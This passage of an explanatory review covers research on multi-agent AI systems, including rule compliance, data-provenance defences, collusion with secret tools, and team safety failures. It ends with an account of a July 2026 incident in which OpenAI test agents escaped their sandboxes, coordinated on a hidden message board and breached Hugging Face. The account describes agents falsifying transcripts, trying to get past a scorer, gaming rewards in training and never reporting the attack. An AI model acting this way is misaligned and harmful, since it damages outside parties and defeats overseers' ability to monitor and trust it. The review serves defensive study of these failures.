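| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
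| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

The effect is small, but some agents evidently treated the limit as a suggested amount to request. An operator who publishes a limit should therefore also explain its purpose.

The goal itself caused a bigger problem for GPT-4.1 Mini. With no limit, efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825 when agents were told to maximise total welfare instead of their own payoff. Some agents reasoned that the common good justified asking for more than their own task needed, and the division became worse when several did so at once. With the welfare goal, a hidden limit raised efficiency to 0.958 and a congestion charge raised it to 0.968.

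Abdullah X noticed this pattern after the planned analysis, so it needs a new test. If it holds, an agent with a more generous goal can still make a group worse off when the rules for sharing are poor.

### Why this rule worked when the market ban failed

Agents in the delegation study gave up little by obeying, since they received 9 for approval and 10 for a violation. In the Cournot market, a firm that moved from full market division to the equilibrium would lose about a fifth of its profit. But agents have also obeyed rules that required a much larger sacrifice. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A rule required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest supplier overall charged $2,800. When the rule was a plain command and the prompt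 mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

Repetition might matter too. The Cournot firms played 50 rounds, kept notes and were told to explore many strategies until they were confident of the most profitable one. The planning agent had six actions and no memory of earlier episodes, so it could not learn that breaking the rule was to its advantage. Yet the instruction that Keppo and colleagues gave their sellers worked in a long repeated game, and on a model that colluded more under the Cournot ban. So neither repetition nor a difference between models can fully explain the results.

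However, models differ a great deal in how often they comply. Across all the conditions that Okamoto and colleagues used to compare them, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate.

The clarity of the rule is the best-supported explanation, partly because the delegation study varied the rule while keeping the models and payoffs the same. Violations fell from 27 with the short prompt to none with the detailed one. The ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote for the Cournot market was vaguer because it left each firm to judge how much specialisation was too much.

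Okamoto and colleagues found that wording affected some models' compliance much more than others'. When they replaced the command with a neutral statement that the state had enacted an environmental regulation, compliance fell from 100% to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only to 96% for GPT-OSS-120B. The neutral statement they quote does not mention the certificate, so missing information, rather than the softer tone, may explain part of the drop.

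Payoffs matter more once a prompt leads the agent to calculate them. When Okamoto and colleagues kept the command but added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so the fine would deter a calculating agent only if detection were certain. Five models still complied every time. For the others, announcing a weak penalty was worse than announcing none, so adding a fine to a written rule can reduce compliance. Pressure from managers also caused many violations, even with the rule still in the prompt.

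A direct test would give the Cournot firms a precise limit, such as a maximum share of output in one product, and leave everything else unchanged. Until someone runs it, the most likely explanation is that models can follow a clear rule against one act, with an acceptable alternative, much more easily than a rule that bans a pattern of behavior and conflicts with their goal.

### Tracking data as it moves between agents

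The provenance guard in the delegation study had a perfect record of the file's origin. In real workflows, agents quote, summarise and combine material from many sources, so someone has to build that record while the agents work.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as agents pass the data on. Suppose a user asks a group of agents to read a configuration file, extract a password-like token and email it to an outside address. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the text and a third drafts the email, and each step might look harmless alone. The token keeps its "credential" label through every message and rewrite. The software holds back irreversible actions, such as sending the email, until it has checked the data's whole path. It releases them only if the task requires the action, the target is authorised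 and the path breaks no fixed rule. A language model helps to assign the labels but cannot remove them.

Across 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time without a defence, 27.5% with the best of three rival defences, and 12.7% with SafeFlow. SafeFlow lowered the completion of harmless tasks from about 95% to 91% and raised false alarms from about 1% to 6%. It added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

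This works only if the labels survive every hand-off. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven kinds of label travel between agents, attack success rose to 22.8%. If even one link goes unrecorded, the system may treat a read and an email as harmless, unrelated actions. Attackers who disguised their requests with the most effective jailbreak technique succeeded 32.3% of the time.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on what happens after the software blocks an action. The software stores an agent's instructions, tool calls and results as database tables, and before each action it checks which records the action's details came from. In the paper's example, a user wants to rebuy a shirt. While looking for a verification code in the user's email, the agent reads an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills. The purchase request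 looks normal, but the product number came from the email rather than the order history, so the software blocks the purchase. It then explains which rule the purchase broke and where the agent can find an acceptable product.

Explaining a violation to the agent makes a large difference to task success. On the AgentDyn benchmark, all three versions of the system reduced successful attacks to about zero. Compared with no defence, ending the task at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 percentage points. Letting the agent continue with only a general warning lowered it by 10.5 points, while letting it continue with a specific explanation raised it by 6.5. The high recovery rate in the delegation study is consistent with this, since those agents could also try something else after a block.

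Averaged over five open-weight models, the attack success rate fell from 30–74% across four benchmarks to 0.2–14%. But the policies have to be written, and when Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 generate them for each task from a few human-corrected examples, some were strict enough to stop Kimi K2.5 from doing legitimate work. The researchers left out leading closed models because these already resisted nearly all the attacks in most of the benchmarks, so the results don't show how much those models would benefit. Most tests also involved only one agent.

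### When several agents handle the same permission

In the main delegation study, too, only the planning agent acts. When it hands the file to a specialist, the software marks the task as complete and no second model runs. The agent also chooses from a fixed list of actions, whereas an agent with a command line could paste the file's contents into a new document with no history. The guard would need a record of that copying as well.

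To limit how much authority agents pass on in longer chains, *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties every permission to a purpose and lets each agent pass on no more authority than it has. In its tests, the system blocked every broad misuse of authority, added only microseconds to each decision and did not stop any task from being completed. It still needs a separate check on content that outsiders can see.

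Existing arrangements may lack this protection. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a prototype for passing permissions between agents. It rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack but did not check that authority narrowed at each hand-off. An intermediary that held the shared signing key could also rewrite the permission and produce valid evidence for the new version. As with the label guard, the record is only as trustworthy as the agents that can change it.

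Several agents can also break a rule together when each holds only part of a secret. If one agent has the digits 12 and another has 34, a check for the access code 1234 will pass both messages, and a third agent can join them. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), using protected records split into pieces. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. Each method allowed 459 of 480 authorised uses.

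The researchers built those cases to isolate the problem, so the figures don't show how often it occurs. When separately running models wrote the messages, a forbidden record was reassembled in only 3 of 60 cases, and the combined check blocked all three. The teams also did poorly at the legitimate work, delivering the authorised record in just 15 of 60 cases.

Checking all the pieces of a record together becomes harder as they are spread among more agents. When Zhang and colleagues divided records among as many agents as possible, their system failed to identify the protected record in 19 of 168 cases, although all the pieces were present. The system let unidentified actions proceed. Blocking them would have been safer but would also have stopped any authorised use that the system failed to recognise.

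## Experiments on teams and shared resources

A protected record was harder to guard when it was divided among more agents. Splitting ordinary work among agents can also worsen the results, even when no agent is trying to break a rule. To find out why, researchers have compared one agent with a group on the same task, or changed the group's members, roles, messages or model.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

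People who share a computing budget or a calendar can each send their own agent to deal with it, or let one agent act for them all. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four settings:

- Between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four users want 288 million tokens of work from a budget of 100 million.
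- Four programmers want their fixes merged before a release, but the machines that test the code can't handle all of them in time.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move and rebook a routine appointment for each of them.
- A group orders food or books a trip together, and one member makes a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

Either a single agent, the coordinator, received every user's request, or each user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

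| Setting | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

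In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team did. Without messages, the teams sharing a token budget reached only 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

Unlike a team, a coordinator sees every request at once and has no reason to favour one user. The teams could therefore have done worse because each agent had only part of the information or because each favoured its own user. The clinic results suggest that information matters a great deal for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol's team trailed its coordinator by 36 percentage points when each patient's details were spread over several calls, but by only 4 points when each patient gave all the details in one call. For Opus 5, the gap only fell from 14 points to 12.

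Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of agents that ever acted on the token budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer who trains agents to leave other people's jobs alone may therefore protect individual users but reduce the amount of valuable work the group finishes, unless somebody else sets the priorities.

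### When identical agents choose at the same moment

When the agents in Anthropic's experiment flooded a job queue with requests, their similarity may have been to blame. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied this kind of crowding in a problem small enough to calculate. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish and chose between two servers, A and B. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and the researchers told every agent that a request to A had just succeeded. A could process six jobs and B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the group finishes

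$$\min(m,6)+\min(b,2)$$

jobs. Seven agents at A and two at B would finish eight, while nine at A finish only six. The agents couldn't see each other's choices, so identical agents with identical prompts can do no better than choose A with the same well-chosen probability. The best value is 0.74, which gives 7.40 jobs on average.

Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B would have raised its chance of success from two thirds to certainty. The agents didn't know at first that nine of them remained, but when the researchers told Claude Haiku 5.5's agents this, they still all chose A. A designer who only makes sure that a bad outcome is not an equilibrium could therefore still get that outcome with such agents.

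The researchers then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one.

| Average jobs finished, out of 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
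| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For the last two columns, the researchers used the same set of prompts but divided them among the groups differently. Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones, so the gain came entirely from better-mixed groups. This was a very clean test of changing the environment, but the change failed with Haiku, whose agents spread out only when the researchers also told them how to use the numbers. A rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and let the others choose raised Haiku's total from 6.00 to 7.33. The same rule lowered GPT-6 Luna's total from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B.

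Showing agents more of each other's activity had mixed effects. Ezaki and colleagues showed 16 GPT-6 Luna agents the previous round's traffic when neither server had failed. All 16 chose server A, the ten that A rejected all moved to server B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. With the traffic hidden, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. But after a failure, agents could learn from the same traffic report that A was working again. In one version, Haiku agents missed 20% of deadlines with the report and 74% without it.

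### How a few agents can change what the rest do

Groups of similar agents also develop habits that none of them had alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five turns and did not know they belonged to a larger group. Whole populations still settled on a single letter, and they did so within 15 rounds with all but the oldest of the four models. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

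Testing one agent would not have revealed which letter the group would settle on. When choosing between the letters Q and M, a single Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. By its third turn, an agent picked M 56% of the time, because the model reacted differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. The preference strengthened in later turns, since an agent that met M more often also succeeded with it more often.

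The researchers then took a population that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. In one case, the population abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

These agents could all meet one another, which is unusual in practice. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 networked agents, using response patterns recorded from four older models. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median number of committed agents needed to take over the group was about 300 if they held the best-connected positions, 1,600 if they held random positions, and 3,500 if they held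 the least-connected ones. For most models, a test in which everyone can meet would have overstated how hard the group was to take over.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that a committed group too small to replace one convention with another directly can sometimes do it in stages, by way of a third, although such routes are rare. An operator who wants a good convention to last should therefore protect the best-connected agents first and test more than one rival convention. Operators shouldn't apply the thresholds to other settings, because these agents had no reason to care which word they used. An agent trained to refuse an action may be much harder to sway than one choosing between Q and M.

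### Roles, messages and responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share a goal, so conflicting goals could not explain a failure. They compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

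The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect predictions, that costs

$$\frac{27\times 4000+73\times 500}{100}=1445$$

dollars per patient. The researchers used the share of cases caught as the safety score. It shows which goal the agents sacrificed more than how good their program was, since a program that treated everyone would score 100%.

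The team's program caught a smaller share than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With the weaker Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, the gaps were 5 points and 1 point. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

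Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways of organising the team. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's code, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked better, but not consistently. A safety specification that the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work helped modestly. Only the lead and the specification together reliably brought the sepsis team back to the level of a single agent. On the recommender, this combination worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

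The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read each run's transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

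| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead seems to help by making sure somebody checks the whole program. The specification doesn't make checking more common, so it probably makes each coder more cautious about its own part. But the model that read the transcripts already had the number of cases the program had missed, which could have influenced what it recorded as noticing harm. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the recommender, consistently accounting for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

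Anthropic found less benefit from roles when it asked swarms of agents to build a fantasy game over 12 hours. The parts of a game have to fit together, whereas in the search for security flaws, one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad: they had baffling interfaces and didn't run at human speed.

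The choice of model mattered more. Swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the code when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Opus 4.6, but most never became part of the game because they conflicted with other changes. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

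A chief executive who hands out assignments does not replace the safety lead, because the assignments can still leave nobody responsible for the finished product. The results of Paliskara and colleagues also suggest that a role helps when it supplies something the group lacks. In the token budget task, adding an agent with no jobs of its own improved the team's performance at every size. When told to rank jobs by value, it did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In the code release task, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one once they knew the order of priority.

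Restricting the checkout to a lead did not help in the group orders, because the problem was how messages arrived. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran the failed orders with a check that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the check, and Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, compared with 30%.

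Letting agents talk more does not replace such a check. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded more often when they couldn't message each other (81%) than when they could (70%). When they failed, they usually had the facts but booked the urgent patient for a later day. In this case it was enough to instruct each agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what it heard and book before ending the call, which raised success to 95%, above the 84% reached with the coordinator.

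### What a more capable model changes

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that limiting agents' capability would not be a simple way to make groups of them safer. Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory instructions that brought them into conflict, and ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Nearly all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to the older models' failure to consider what the other copies were trying to do.

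The truce rate overstates how peaceful the stronger models were. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out first and only later restored their access, and Anthropic counts such runs as truces. On a live system, an hour without access could do real damage. A more skilled agent can win by force sooner, so a group may depend on its members' restraint before anyone has had time to negotiate.

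In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by holding a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers then gave up the work their users had assigned. This ended the fight, but the people who gave the conflicting instructions should have made the decision.

Capability helped more clearly when the agents had to combine what they knew. Anthropic gave groups of four a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which favoured the right option when combined with the others'. In about 85% of 400 runs, a majority of the agents in the Mythos 5 group voted for the right option. For the other models the figure was between 17% and 36%, which is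 worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The weaker models were also easier to mislead. An agent had to make decisions from four scouts' reports, and one scout lied at a rate the researchers controlled. Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making an agent more suspicious would help against the lying scout, but it would also make an agent in the group decision more likely to dismiss a colleague with the decisive fact.

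But other experiments show that better models will not fix groups by themselves. Mythos Preview lost more than any other model when it worked on the sepsis program in a team. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, though both models are old now. Several capable models did poorly because they withheld information when they gained nothing by sharing it, and small rewards led them to share. Models that failed for lack of skill instead needed an explicit procedure, which roughly doubled their results. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that also found no reliable link between stronger reasoning and cooperation.

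Rewards and penalties are harder to judge in simulations where the agents can't respond to them. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that strict rules cut a group's total welfare by more than 40% without making it safer. But most of their agents followed fixed scripts, so a tax on harm could reduce their earnings but not make them do less harm.

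### Offering agents a secret advantage

In the experiments on teams, nobody invited the agents to cheat. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, researchers did, by offering agents in two games a private channel to one other player or a stream of secret hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could decline without penalty. Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

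One of the games was Liar's Bar, the bluffing game in which colluders stopped challenging each other. Of the 1,869 private messages examined, about 80% revealed the sender's cards and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner. In the other game, Cleanup, four agents pick apples beside a shared river, and the trees stop bearing fruit if nobody cleans the water. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. After two agents formed a secret alliance, the other two almost stopped cleaning and freezing, and their scores barely grew.

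The study measures how evenly scores are spread among the four players, where 1 means that all scores are equal. In Cleanup, this measure fell from 0.94 without secret tools to 0.67 with the channel and 0.79 with the hints. In Liar's Bar, it fell from 0.74 to 0.60 with the channel and 0.69 with the hints. The channel results are more informative because the hints in Liar's Bar included an instruction for partners to spare each other, while agents with the channel came up with this themselves.

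The researchers tried several ways to make agents turn the offer down:

- When the offer raised ethical concerns about using the tool, acceptance fell to between 0 and 16% among the larger models. Three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half the time.
- A further warning about disqualification or lost points lowered acceptance among those three to between 33% and 65%.
- Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models didn't change at all.
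- A partner that refused was very effective. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance.

The fall in acceptance after an ethical warning offers little protection, because somebody who wants agents to collude will not include one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the channel every time when the offer called it unfair and accepted it every time when the wording was neutral. An operator can do more by not providing private channels and by mixing in models that tend to refuse, although the second measure fails if the others learn to choose a different partner. The evidence about actual play is narrower than the evidence about acceptance, because only four small open-weight models, with seven or eight billion parameters, played the games with the tools. The researchers asked the larger models only whether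 they would accept the tools.

### From a test to a deployed group

Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund holds less than 120 units at the end, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. Six copies that always give 2 reach exactly 120 and keep 20 units each. This looks like careful cooperation, but they would give the same amount if *p* were 0.1, when giving nothing would leave them with 36 units on average, or if the other five players gave nothing and the target were out of reach. A test can distinguish a fixed habit from a response to the situation only if it varies the stakes and the partners.

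A good result on one task is weak evidence of safety on another. Mythos Preview's teams were nearly as safe as a single agent on the recommender, but much less safe on the sepsis program. Testing more widely is expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios by Paliskara and colleagues once, with one Opus 5 agent per user, takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

Agents may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. When the researchers didn't mention an evaluator, Claude Opus 5 accepted the secret channel in every trial, even though the offer described the channel as unfair. When they told it that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision, it accepted in only 20% of trials, but few deployed agents will be told this.

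Tests are more useful for comparing two versions of the same group. A company that plans to use a team of coding agents can run it on its own tasks with and without a safety lead, and keep the lead if the results improve. It should repeat the comparison when it changes the model, since almost every remedy in these experiments worked for some models and failed for others. But somebody must have the authority to appoint a lead. There may be nobody in charge when different people send their agents to a shared workspace, or when agents find a way to communicate without their developer's knowledge.

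## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In those experiments, researchers assembled the teams and decided what each agent could see. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group that nobody had planned, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own technical report also describes what happened in training and what the company has changed.

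### From notes in May to an attack in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Each agent got a program with a specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve secret data, called the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent in its own sandbox, with no access to the other agents or the internet. But all the agents fetched software packages from one shared service.

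Agents had been leaving messages on that service since the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it wrote a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden access. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

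On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and started a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found another way to leave messages.

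Within three hours of the first message on the main new board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board.

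On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for other agents to use. The next morning it found a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. The share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

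### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Much of their effort, including the attack itself, went into getting past this check, which Wijk and colleagues understand OpenAI never ran.

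Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. Eighty-nine also hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face's data would help them but expected to find something the board could use.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, and every alteration they found was a small, obvious test. In their reasoning, the agents wrote about wanting to fool the automated scorer and rarely about deceiving people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave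 the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

The agents were surprisingly willing to make sacrifices for the group. Several projects depended on experiments that would probably ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators recruited agents that were almost out of budget and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises to run them. One agent agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left. It reasoned that its chances might already be near zero because it had seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify it.

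One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan. When one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. Hundreds of agents were breaking into the same company's servers around this time, so the board's rules could restrain a single agent without keeping the group within its task.

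Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some saw no way to report the attack, and at least one thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its job. A simple reporting channel would have solved the first problem, but getting agents to see reporting as their job would have required changing the agents or their instructions.

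### What the investigators could see

These findings come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who had unusual access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, received raw transcripts and a copy of the main board, and traced more than 95% of a sample of messages to agents whose transcripts they had. But they couldn't query the internal model that drove the attack or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

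OpenAI asked for the investigation to consider whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards or the planned remedies. The independent evidence is therefore much better on what the environment contributed than on what training did, and the public depends on OpenAI's account of the role of training.

The transcripts were also a selected sample, because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion or use of the board. They show how agents behaved once they were on the board, but the investigators had no transcripts from agents that were given the same tasks and never looked for it, so they can't tell why some agents looked for the board and others didn't.

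Because there was so much data, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out deliberate deception. This case supports Anderson's recommendation that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

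Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, they say, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What the environment contributed

The strongest evidence for an environmental cause is the list of tasks the agents discussed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If *D* is the number of tasks discussed, an unsolved task was

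$$\frac{0.93D/198}{0.07D/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of their targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating, and the instructions told it that cheating would fail.

The effects of task difficulty and working time are hard to separate, because an agent with a hard task keeps working after others have finished and so has longer to explore its surroundings. The figure of 47 shows where the board's members came from, but not how much less active the board would have been without the unsolved tasks.

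The agents' belief about the scorer made knowing the flag seem insufficient, so they researched how to cheat. Graber's model describes this situation, except that here the check was imaginary. A real check, with the unalterable record that Graber recommends, would have served OpenAI better.

Many agents were trying to cheat separately, and the shared package service led them to do it together. The service did not isolate its users' activity, so an agent could notice others working in parallel before any of them had tried to communicate. OpenAI ran so many agents at once, some for days, that a message left by one agent was likely to get an answer.

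Sharing also weakened each agent's budget limit. The agent that founded the main board was running low when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. A cap on each agent's use would not have ended the project, because agents could pass their knowledge to any agent with budget left.

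### What the agents brought with them

OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Other models might have given up when the tasks proved impossible. OpenAI had also run both models with reduced refusals of hacking requests and without safety classifiers. It did this deliberately, because a test can't measure a model's full hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. But such refusals also protect companies that have nothing to do with the test, and the agents had little of that restraint left.

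Training had also rewarded cheating. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a full reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but had no tool for setting it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time directly and earned the reward. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run behind the internal model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

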